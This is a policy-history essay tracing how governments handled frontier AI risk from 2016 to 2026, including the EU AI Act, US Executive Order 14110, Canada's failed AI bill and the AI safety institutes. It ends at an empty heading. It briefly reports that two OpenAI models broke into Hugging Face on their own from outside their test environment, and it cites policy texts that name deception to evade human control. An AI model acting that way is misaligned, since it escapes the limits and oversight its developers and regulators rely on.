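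The signatories of the OECD text agreed that AI systems must be “robust, safe and secure throughout their life cycle”. This wording is broad enough to cover a frontier model, but it does not specify which dangers to test for or how much risk is too much. Robustness alone would not be enough, since a model that reliably helps criminals write malware is robust in the ordinary engineering sense.

### Superintelligence in official documents

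Officials had considered the most extreme risks before the first wave began. In October 2016, the Obama White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. On page 8, the council discusses an “intelligence explosion”, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems until machines far surpass people. In the worst case the council describes, humans lose control of their future or become extinct.

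The council concluded that such concerns “should have little impact on current policy”. It expected general AI, a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks, to be decades away. It also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, the government would build the capacity to handle more serious risks by dealing with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and by funding research on longer-term ones.

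Whether this is true depends on how much the two kinds of work overlap. Better computer security helps protect against both ordinary thieves and a very capable AI model, but checking a lending program for racial bias teaches officials little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The council's own recommendations also went somewhat beyond present problems. It wanted a government subcommittee to watch for milestones that might signal the approach of general AI, and it wanted companies to tell the government voluntarily when they were likely to reach one (page 24). It warned that competition could make commercial laboratories more secretive, which would make their progress harder to monitor.

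The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, followed the White House's work on AI in 2016. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) noted that the White House report covered open problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper of that year on how learning systems can cause unintended harm. MIRI also quoted President Obama, who thought general AI was still “a reasonably long way away” and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats.

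The Lords were more dismissive. They wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks were “far more mundane, yet still pressing” (page 6). They saw little or no progress towards general AI, so they used “AI” to mean narrow systems unless they stated otherwise (paragraph 16). In January 2026 the same House was preparing to debate loss of control over AI, with a briefing written by the House of Lords Library. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had warned of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight.

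Parts of the Lords committee's 2018 report look better in hindsight. One of the committee's five proposed principles was that nobody should give AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings" (paragraph 417). The committee also repeated a warning from Cambridge researchers that countries racing to build better AI might neglect safety (paragraph 397), and recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019 (paragraph 403). Ministers replied to that recommendation by describing their new AI bodies and the Sector Deal's funding, without mentioning a summit (paragraphs 112–113), and Britain did not host one until November 2023.

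### What later governments could use

Governments that took up frontier risk in 2023 could build on earlier work. American officials could return to the idea of tracking milestones with the companies' help. Britain had an Office for AI and a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, although neither had the job of testing models for severe harms. Chinese regulators could cite a State Council plan that already called for security assessments. The OECD's principles gave most of these countries common language for a joint statement.

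Britain's preference for relying on existing regulators was less helpful. A medicines regulator can examine an AI tool for diagnosis, and a financial regulator can examine one for lending. But a general-purpose model can do both jobs and thousands of others, and someone can misuse it outside any regulated industry. Under the 2018 arrangement, no regulator was clearly responsible for examining such a model before its release.

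## 2020–2022: Laws and revised strategies before ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the EU was already negotiating a general law on AI, and Canada had a bill before Parliament. British ministers had written in an official strategy that they took the risk of misaligned general AI seriously. Generative AI's sudden popularity cannot explain these developments. Some other changes in these years only added money to the plans of 2017–2019.

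### Larger budgets

Germany's update of December 2020 is the clearest case of continuity. The government raised its planned AI spending up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion, using money from its pandemic recovery package. The update gave more attention to health, the climate and European cooperation, but kept the strategy's aims and most of its instruments. This is a first-order change on Hall's scale, and the outcome for frontier risk was persistence.

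Canada's 2021 budget added C$443.8 million to the C$125 million of the first strategy. The largest share, C$185 million, was for turning research into products. The budget again funded CIFAR and the three AI institutes, which could reflect path dependence or simply a belief that the institutes worked well. Canada's approach also persisted, though with more weight on business than in 2017.

### The United States: leadership as a security matter

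The US Congress wrote the leadership aim into law. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 was part of the annual defence act, which took effect on 1 January 2021 after Congress overrode President Trump's veto. The AI act created a coordinating office in the White House and authorised about $4.8 billion over five years for AI work at the National Science Foundation, although Congress still had to approve the spending each year. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Only Congress can repeal a statute, so the growth programme had firmer legal protection than the safety measures President Biden later based on an executive order.

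Congress had also set up a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. It wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and American chip-making to stay two generations ahead of China's.

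The commissioners also discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, which now count as frontier risks. But they mostly expected the danger to come from a hostile state using AI, so their main remedy was to build faster than that state and deny it the best chips. Danger from the models themselves would be a reason to test American models too. The commissioners did ask for better testing, but mainly of systems that the military and other agencies would use.

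On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A few weeks earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia had told investors that new licence rules put about $400 million of its sales in a single quarter at risk. The first strategies had treated growth and national standing as one aim, but here the two conflicted, and the government chose national standing. The restrictions reflected a change in priorities but imposed no duties on domestic developers of frontier models, so on frontier risk the economic framing still persisted in the United States.

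### Britain's sentence on general AI

Britain's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower". In the section on governance, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. A non-aligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Three years earlier, the Lords committee had seen little or no progress towards general AI.

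Ministers made the Office for AI responsible for coordinating the government's assessment of long-term AI safety, and promised to work with defence officials and researchers to prevent catastrophic risks. They did not create a testing body or impose duties on developers. In a July 2022 policy paper, they again left regulation to the existing regulators, guided by principles without legal force.

The economic framing persisted, but this case is also good evidence against a strong version of the path-dependence argument. British officials recognised loss of control as a risk fourteen months before ChatGPT, even though their strategy was openly competitive, but they had no instrument for dealing with it.

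### The EU's case for a law

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out a “twin objective” of promoting the use of AI and addressing its risks. The Commission hoped to attract more than €20 billion of investment a year to promote AI, and proposed a law to address the risks. It argued that the law would also speed up adoption, because lack of trust was “a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI” and clear rules would reassure customers and give companies legal certainty.

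British ministers had made nearly the same argument about trust in 2018 but concluded that a general AI law would be inappropriate, so the argument alone cannot explain why the EU wanted one. One difference is that the EU has a single market to protect. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, had called for five levels of regulation, from none to a complete ban. Denmark was trying out a data ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certificate. A company selling software across Europe might soon have faced different rules in each country, so even officials who cared only about growth had a reason to want a single European law.

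The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers measures for the internal market. It named the proper functioning of that market as the law's primary objective.

This wording is therefore poor evidence of what the officials cared about most. Even an official concerned only with discrimination would have had to write about the market, because Article 114 would not otherwise apply. The officials also faced political pressure that had little to do with trade. In her 2019 political guidelines, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on the “human and ethical implications of AI”, and in 2020 the European Parliament had asked for a law on ethical principles.

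### Four tiers, sorted by purpose

The proposal sorted uses of AI into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Unacceptable risk** | Social scoring by public authorities, harmful subliminal manipulation | A ban |
| **High risk** | Safety components of medical devices, hiring software | Checks before sale, and duties on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security |
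| **Limited risk** | Chatbots | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine |
| **Minimal risk** | Spam filters | No new duties |

The White Paper had suggested classing an AI system as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were risky. A hospital's appointment software would not normally qualify, even though health care is a sensitive sector. The 2021 proposal replaced this test with two high-risk categories: safety components of products that already needed an outside check, and a list of other uses. In both, the tier depended on the system's *intended purpose*, as in EU product-safety law.

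This works well for a toy or a lift, because the maker knows what it is for. A model that can draft a cover letter, a phishing email or a computer virus has no single purpose. In a summary of the proposal, Pingen (2021) placed chatbots in the limited-risk tier. As a chatbot, such a model would therefore have been in that tier unless someone put it to a listed use.

The Commission had no obvious way to add frontier risk to the high-risk list either. It had filled the list with uses whose risks had already appeared or probably would soon, and it could add new uses only within the areas already listed. The White Paper had also excluded measures against criminal misuse of AI from its scope, and had assumed that "humans determine and programme the goals" of an AI system, which would make loss of control hardly a problem. The Commission expected national supervisors to need between 1 and 25 full-time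 staff per country. That might be enough to check documents and inspect products, but not to test the most capable models.

The Commission built its new AI law largely on existing law for machinery, toys and medical devices. That choice probably did more than the competitiveness frame to keep general-purpose systems out of the first draft. It also shows some path dependence, which started with those product laws rather than the AI strategies. af Malmborg (2021), in *EU's Artificial intelligence policy*, expected little path dependence because AI policy was a new field.

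In November 2022 the AI Act was still a proposal. It would have added legal duties alongside the growth programmes, a form of layering, but those duties addressed everyday harms such as unfair hiring. For frontier risk, the EU's original economic framing persisted.

### France and general-purpose systems

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the European Union, whose presidency rotates among them every six months. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed that a general-purpose system should not fall under the Act merely because someone sold it. Under this proposal, a start-up that bought a language model and turned it into hiring software would carry all the duties, while the model's developer would have none.

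The French presidency reversed this on 13 May 2022, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022). Its definition of a general-purpose system covered question answering, translation, and audio and video generation, which comes close to describing the products that became famous within a year. If such a system could be put to a high-risk use, its developer would have to manage risks, meet standards for data, accuracy and security, keep technical documents for ten years, and give downstream companies the information they needed to comply. The French left out duties for automatic record-keeping and human oversight, and let developers assess their own compliance.

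These duties had two large exemptions. One covered small and medium-sized companies. The other covered any larger developer that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

The French wanted to share responsibility more fairly between the companies that make general systems and those that build on them. They still considered industry's interests. In a progress report from the same week, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), they described making many of the high-risk requirements “less stringent or burdensome” and reducing penalties for small firms, to balance protecting rights with growth and competitiveness. The general-purpose rules may also have suited European industry, since the largest developers were American and the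 exemption protected smaller European ones, though the French did not give this as a reason.

The French text still tied every duty to the listed high-risk uses, so it would have created no new obligations for a model that was dangerous in some other way. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models came only with the final law, but regulation of such systems was already under discussion six months before ChatGPT.

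### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022, six days before it launched the second phase of its AI strategy. Most of the bill reformed privacy law. Its third part, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, surprised many because no significant consultation had preceded it, according to Mondaq's *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*.

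The bill's main duties applied to companies responsible for "high-impact systems". They would have to identify and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, monitor whether their measures worked, publish a description of each system, and notify the government of material harm. The bill left the government to define "high-impact" later, by regulation, so members of Parliament had to debate the duties without knowing which companies they would cover. In *AIDA companion document overview and questions* (2023), the lawyer Barry Sookman described considerable unease that the bill was only a shell.

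Ministers tried to answer this in March 2023 with the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. In assessing a system, they would consider how severe its possible harm was, how many people used it, whether people could opt out, and whether another law already covered the risk. The document's examples were software that screens applicants for jobs or credit, biometric identification, online recommendation systems, and systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving cars.

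None of these is a frontier model. The bill defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual, which would have covered the victims of a cyberattack but not damage to the state or democracy. The duties on making a system available would not have applied to developers who released only a model as open source, because ministers did not regard a model alone as a complete AI system. The bill's new criminal offences for reckless or malicious uses that cause serious harm came closest to addressing frontier risk, but they would normally have applied after the damage.

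The minister of innovation, science and industry would enforce the Act. The same minister's department was responsible for the AI strategy, for which the government had by then allocated C$568 million. A new AI and Data Commissioner would help with enforcement, but as an official of that department. The law firm Blakes pointed out in *Federal government proposes new law* that Canada's Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, is an independent agent of Parliament. If a company that the department had helped to build released a harmful product, the minister would have to choose between penalising the company and protecting an investment.

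The government argued in its defence that policy and enforcement should “move together as the technology evolves”. The argument has some merit, since a regulator that knows the industry may write better rules. But critics had reason to question which role would come first. The companion document, meant to reassure Canadians about safety, also forecast an AI market worth more than C$2 trillion by 2030 and promised that the commissioner would begin with education and assistance before moving to enforcement.

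After ChatGPT, the government tried to fix the bill. On 28 November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee the full text of his amendments (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023)). They listed classes of high-impact systems, brought the bill closer to the EU's, strengthened the commissioner's role and added obligations for general-purpose systems. Developers of systems like ChatGPT would have to ensure Canadians could identify AI-generated content (Mondaq, *Legislative update minister of innovation science and industry releases proposed amendments*). In this case generative AI clearly changed the text, since the original bill had no category for general-purpose systems.

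The amendments satisfied neither side. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the high-impact classes were still too vague and would discourage companies from using AI. Unions, artists' organisations and human rights groups thought the bill protected people too little, and the Assembly of First Nations warned that the failure to consult First Nations would probably lead to a lawsuit. The committee heard 137 witnesses and received 113 briefs (Attard-Frost, 2025, *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*). It was still reviewing the bill clause by clause on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was suspended, ending all pending bills.

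Attard-Frost blames the bill's unclear scope, its drafting behind closed doors with selected industry representatives, and a collapsing government. The suspension alone does not fully explain the bill's failure, because the committee had begun its study in April 2023 and had not finished after twenty months. Bundling the Act with a contested privacy reform probably also hurt its chances.

The competitiveness frame was probably one reason the Canadian bill failed. Ministers left the definition open partly to avoid "undue impacts on the AI ecosystem", and the industry department's double role made people who wanted a stronger law distrust them. But the European Commission also justified its law by its benefits to the market, and that law survived. The Commission had held a public consultation before drafting it, and received 1,215 responses. How the Canadian government prepared its bill may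 have mattered more than how it framed AI.

Canada attempted layering, but the result in law was persistence. The strategy kept its funding, and no federal statute placed duties on frontier developers. Even if Parliament had passed the amended bill in early 2024, companies would have had no duties under it before 2026, because the government had planned at least two years of consultation and drafting before the Act took effect.

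## 2023–2024: How North America and Europe responded to generative AI

If generative AI ever reset the economic framing, it was in the year or so after ChatGPT's release, when President Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models, 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic harm from AI, and EU negotiators agreed on legal duties for general-purpose models.

The alarm came largely from people who build AI. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to require licensing of the most capable models. He and hundreds of researchers later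 signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how ChatGPT also made investors afraid of missing out. In the same months, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and Google's managers declared a "code red". Governments therefore had new reasons both to restrain AI companies and to want domestic ones.

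| Date | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2023** | British White Paper | None |
| **July 2023** | US companies' commitments to the White House | Voluntary |
| **September 2023** | Canada's code of conduct | Voluntary |
| **30 October 2023** | Executive Order 14110 | Binding duty to report |
| **30 October 2023** | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Voluntary |
| **November 2023** | Bletchley Declaration | Political statement |
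| **December 2023** | Agreement on the EU's AI Act | Binding duties on models from August 2025 |
| **May 2024** | Seoul commitments | Voluntary |
| **July 2025** | EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |

### Britain: from the White Paper to Bletchley

The UK government published its White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a week after the open letter. It kept the 2022 plan of leaving AI to existing regulators and proposed no new legislation at first. Ministers argued that specific rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT would be “premature” and might stifle innovation, but conceded in the same passage that such a model was unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit (case study 3.9).

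The UK's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, named existential risk from artificial general intelligence as a “high impact but low probability” risk for a central unit to monitor (Box 3.2). It also raised the possibility of a legal duty to report models above a certain size, measured by training computation. But it said that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk, and it gave a new Foundation Model Taskforce the job of building British capability (paragraph 92). The foreword promised £900 million for computing.

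The taskforce's purpose changed within months of receiving £100 million in April. In May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety and chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce and report directly to the prime minister. Hogarth was an investor who had publicly warned against a race to build “God-like AI”. Under him the taskforce hired researchers to test models for severe harms, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

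The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November. The United States, China and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause “serious, even catastrophic, harm”, and it named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. Neither the declaration nor the testing agreement was legally binding.

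Hall's test for a change of goals is whether authority moves to different people, and in Britain some of it did. Officials who took the risk of losing control of AI seriously gained money and direct access to the prime minister, but no power over companies. A week before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. In February 2024 ministers responded to the White Paper's consultation in a document with the same title, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They praised the new institute as the first of its kind and accepted that developers of the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, but set no date. The Labour government elected that July promised such rules but introduced no bill that year.

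Britain also did not fund AI safety by cutting its spending on growth. Sunak's government tripled its planned spending on a national AI computing resource to £300 million at the time of the summit. Labour cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects in August 2024, but ministers said the previous government had never budgeted for them. Britain had added a testing body alongside its growth programme, a form of layering, without changing the law.

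### Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration also started with promises from companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House they would test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. On 30 October Biden made part of this compulsory in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023).

The reporting duties applied to "dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k) defined these as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such threats are helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against misuse still counted, which makes sense because users can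 sometimes remove or bypass them.

Under section 4.2, a company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to tell the federal government about:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights (the trained parameters), and how it guarded them against theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company did to improve them.

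Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions, the duties covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold reflects the worry that a fairly small specialised model could help design a pathogen. The duties also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take just under twelve days, but real training runs use perhaps a third to a half of a cluster's theoretical speed, so about a month is more realistic. Officials would thus learn of the few sites where a company could quickly train a model above the threshold.

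Biden could impose the duty to report without a new statute because the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets presidents demand information from industry. Wilful refusal is a crime, so the duty was binding. Presidents mostly use the act to make factories fill military orders first, and Republican critics objected that Congress had written it to secure supplies for national defence, not to supervise a new technology.

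The same legal basis limited what Biden could require. Companies had to report red-team results, but they did not need approval to release a model, whatever the results. The reporting threshold was also high. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, and no released model was publicly known to have passed it while the order was in force. The duty to report training plans could still give officials early warning. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

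Biden's order kept the aim of leadership. In section 2(b) he promised to attract the world's AI talent “not just to study, but to stay”, so that future technologies would be “made in America”. In section 2(h) he wrote that leadership also meant pioneering the safeguards for AI. The order left the National AI Initiative Act and its research programmes in place. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators endorsed the security commission's earlier target of $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research. Biden's order therefore added a reporting duty to the economic framing without displacing it.

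### Canada's voluntary code

On 27 September 2023, while Canada's AI bill was still before Parliament, industry minister François-Philippe Champagne launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. Signatories promised to assess foreseeable harms, including those from malicious use, and to test their systems with adversarial methods. Those offering systems to the public also promised to have them audited by outsiders before release and to provide a free way to detect their output, such as a watermark. The first signatories included the language-model developer Cohere, BlackBerry and the telephone company Telus.

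The code had no regulator, reporting duty or penalty. It also did not single out frontier models, so a firm with a customer-service chatbot made much the same promises as Cohere. Champagne meant the code to last only until Parliament passed the bill, but Parliament never did. Some in the industry thought even the code was too much. Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, said that Canada needed more builders and fewer referees.

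Signatories also promised to support Canada's AI industry and to use AI for inclusive and sustainable growth. In the 2024 budget, ministers set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, including about C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million, or 2%, for a safety institute. The small share for the institute doesn't by itself prove that the government neglected safety, but the money for growth was now more than four times the total for both phases of the old strategy, and developers still had no new legal duties.

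### Hiroshima and Seoul

Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in 2023. The group's leaders started a process on generative AI at their Hiroshima summit in May, and published principles and a code of conduct for developers on 30 October. According to Kraus, the code includes testing for biological threats, investment in cybersecurity and evaluation of “self-replicating” models. Ben Buchanan, then Biden's AI adviser, said G7 officials “built heavily upon” the commitments AI companies had made to the White House in July.

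Much of the G7's code of conduct began as promises American companies had made to their own government. The G7 extended these promises to developers in other countries but did not give any authority the power to check compliance.

The promises made in Seoul in May 2024 were more precise. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks stating the level at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu signed along with the large American developers.

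Taken literally, this was the strongest commitment of the period, since a company that kept it would sometimes have to give up a profitable product. However, each company chose its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and could rewrite its framework later.

At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU named safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals, which gave growth a more prominent place than it had at the Bletchley summit. In a separate statement, ministers from a larger group of governments agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, but China did not sign it.

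### The fight over Europe's AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of *foundation models*, large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. By the autumn, Parliament and Spain, which held the Council presidency, also wanted stricter rules for the most powerful of these models. The proposal called for red-team tests before release and audits afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

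France, Germany and Italy objected on 18 November in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, and they rejected a two-tier approach. They wanted “mandatory self-regulation”, in which each developer would publish a model card describing the model's size, intended uses, limits and results in tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but they might be introduced after a further assessment for repeated, uncorrected breaches of the transparency requirements.

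Under this plan, a developer that published an honest model card for a dangerous model might never face a penalty. The three governments also suggested that the codes follow the Hiroshima principles, which were less than three weeks old. In effect, they were proposing to rely on international promises instead of European law.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French start-up Mistral, defended their position by comparing models to the programming language C, in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). Criminals write malware in C, but governments ban the malware, not the language. The comparison fails for cyberattacks, because a capable enough model might find the weak point in a network for anyone who asks, which C does not do.

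### Did France reverse itself?

Kraus calls the French position a volte-face because it came 18 months after France had proposed to bring general-purpose systems under the Act. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* also describes a U-turn, by all three governments. Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022, the month of the French proposal, and became a co-founder of Mistral in April 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes O as saying in 2022 that “we need more regulation”, even if Europe's rules then differed from America's. In 2023 he helped start an open letter from 150 companies against the draft Act.

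O told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that his views had not changed "one iota" (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026)). He said the original Act was balanced, but the letter that Musk signed then prompted the European Commission to regulate large models urgently. He said this was the first time the EU had regulated a technology instead of its uses.

He has a point. The French text of 2022 tied every duty to a high-risk use, and in November 2023 France still accepted rules for general-purpose *systems*. It opposed duties on the underlying *models* regardless of use, which hardly anyone had proposed in 2022. But France did retreat on enforcement. Instead of the legal duties of 2022, it now wanted developers to write model cards, without penalties at first. O also overstated the burden when he said that developers need authorisation above a certain level of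 training computation. They have to notify the Commission instead.

### Mistral and the national champions

Industrial policy probably explains much of the French retreat. In June 2023, Vanham and Gordon reported from Paris that President Macron's first response to generative AI was to “invest like crazy” (*France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity*). That month Mistral, then two months old, raised €105 million. O warned that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company. On 17 November, the day before the joint paper, Macron told a start-up event that regulation must be “controlled, not punitive” (Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023)).

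German ministers had a domestic company to protect, the start-up Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory counts twelve meetings between the company and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha asked the government to regulate applications, not models. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that this approach was necessary for a place in the “top AI league” (The Decoder).

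The timing is consistent with these companies having influenced policy, but it doesn't show how much difference they made. American companies were lobbying against the same rules, and ministers who had wanted a European champion since 2018 may have needed little persuading. Mistral's interests also differed from Europe's. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the company was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. The deal they announced in February 2024, under which Microsoft would invest €15 million, made it harder to argue that looser rules would make Europe less dependent on American firms.

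This episode is among the clearest cases of economic aims limiting a response to frontier risk. It is weaker evidence of path dependence because, although the aim was old, Mistral, the company that lobbied for it, did not exist when France wrote its strategy.

### The duties that survived

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a 36-hour final session. Corporate Europe Observatory considers it a victory for industry, because it dropped most of what Parliament had wanted for ordinary models. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable". But Macron said days later that regulating AI in this way was "not a good idea" and could harm Europe's competitiveness (Brussels Signal, *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says*, 2023).

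But the two-tier approach that France, Germany and Italy had opposed became law. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement, and this exemption helped Mistral.

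Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and open-source models are not exempt. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires these developers to run state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The legal definition of systemic risk is broader than frontier risk because it includes harm to fundamental rights, but the Act's recitals also name loss of control and help with chemical and biological weapons.

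The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies had models with systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model trained with less computation if it is equally capable, and must update the threshold as technology changes. The July 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

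According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold at the time of the deal. The threshold therefore suited both those worried about severe harm, because it covered the most capable model then available, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which fell below it for the time being.

The EU raised its growth spending too. On 24 January 2024 the Commission created the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and announced a package for start-ups that it expected to generate around €4 billion of public and private investment in generative AI by 2027. Like the United States, the EU added new duties while keeping its growth policy, but its duties went beyond reporting and were protected by statute.

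### From law to practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk but does not specify how. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that does, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories write a framework that states which risks they will accept, much as companies had promised at Seoul, and report to the AI Office on each model before release.

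The code also covers how companies organise themselves. Commitment 8, for example, requires companies to make specific people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risk, and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while Meta refused and Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. For companies that had also signed at Seoul, the law now backed their promise about severe risk.

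The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

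The EU unit that evaluates AI models had only 36 staff that summer (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, before the new powers took effect, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao (2026), in *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" stage*).

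## 2023–2026: The AI safety institutes

A government that wants to limit frontier risk must be able to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do this. By February 2025 the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, India, France and China had set up bodies with similar tasks, at least on paper. These institutes are the only wholly new kind of body that governments created in response to frontier risk. Their closest equivalent in the first wave was the shared test platform in China's 2017 plan.

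### Britain builds a laboratory

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British institute's founding document, gave it the job of making sure that the country and the world were not "caught off guard" by progress in AI. The institute was to study the most advanced models, open-source or closed, and its remit covered both safety and security.

The institute grew quickly. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, counted more than 30 technical researchers and announced an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. Now called the AI Security Institute, it later reported having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority use of a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with attracting strong researchers even though private companies pay more, and with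 finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

The institute has also stayed close to the centre of government. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, as the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the British Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to the new prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has outlasted two prime ministers and a change of governing party, as punctuated-equilibrium theory would predict.

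### What testers do with a model

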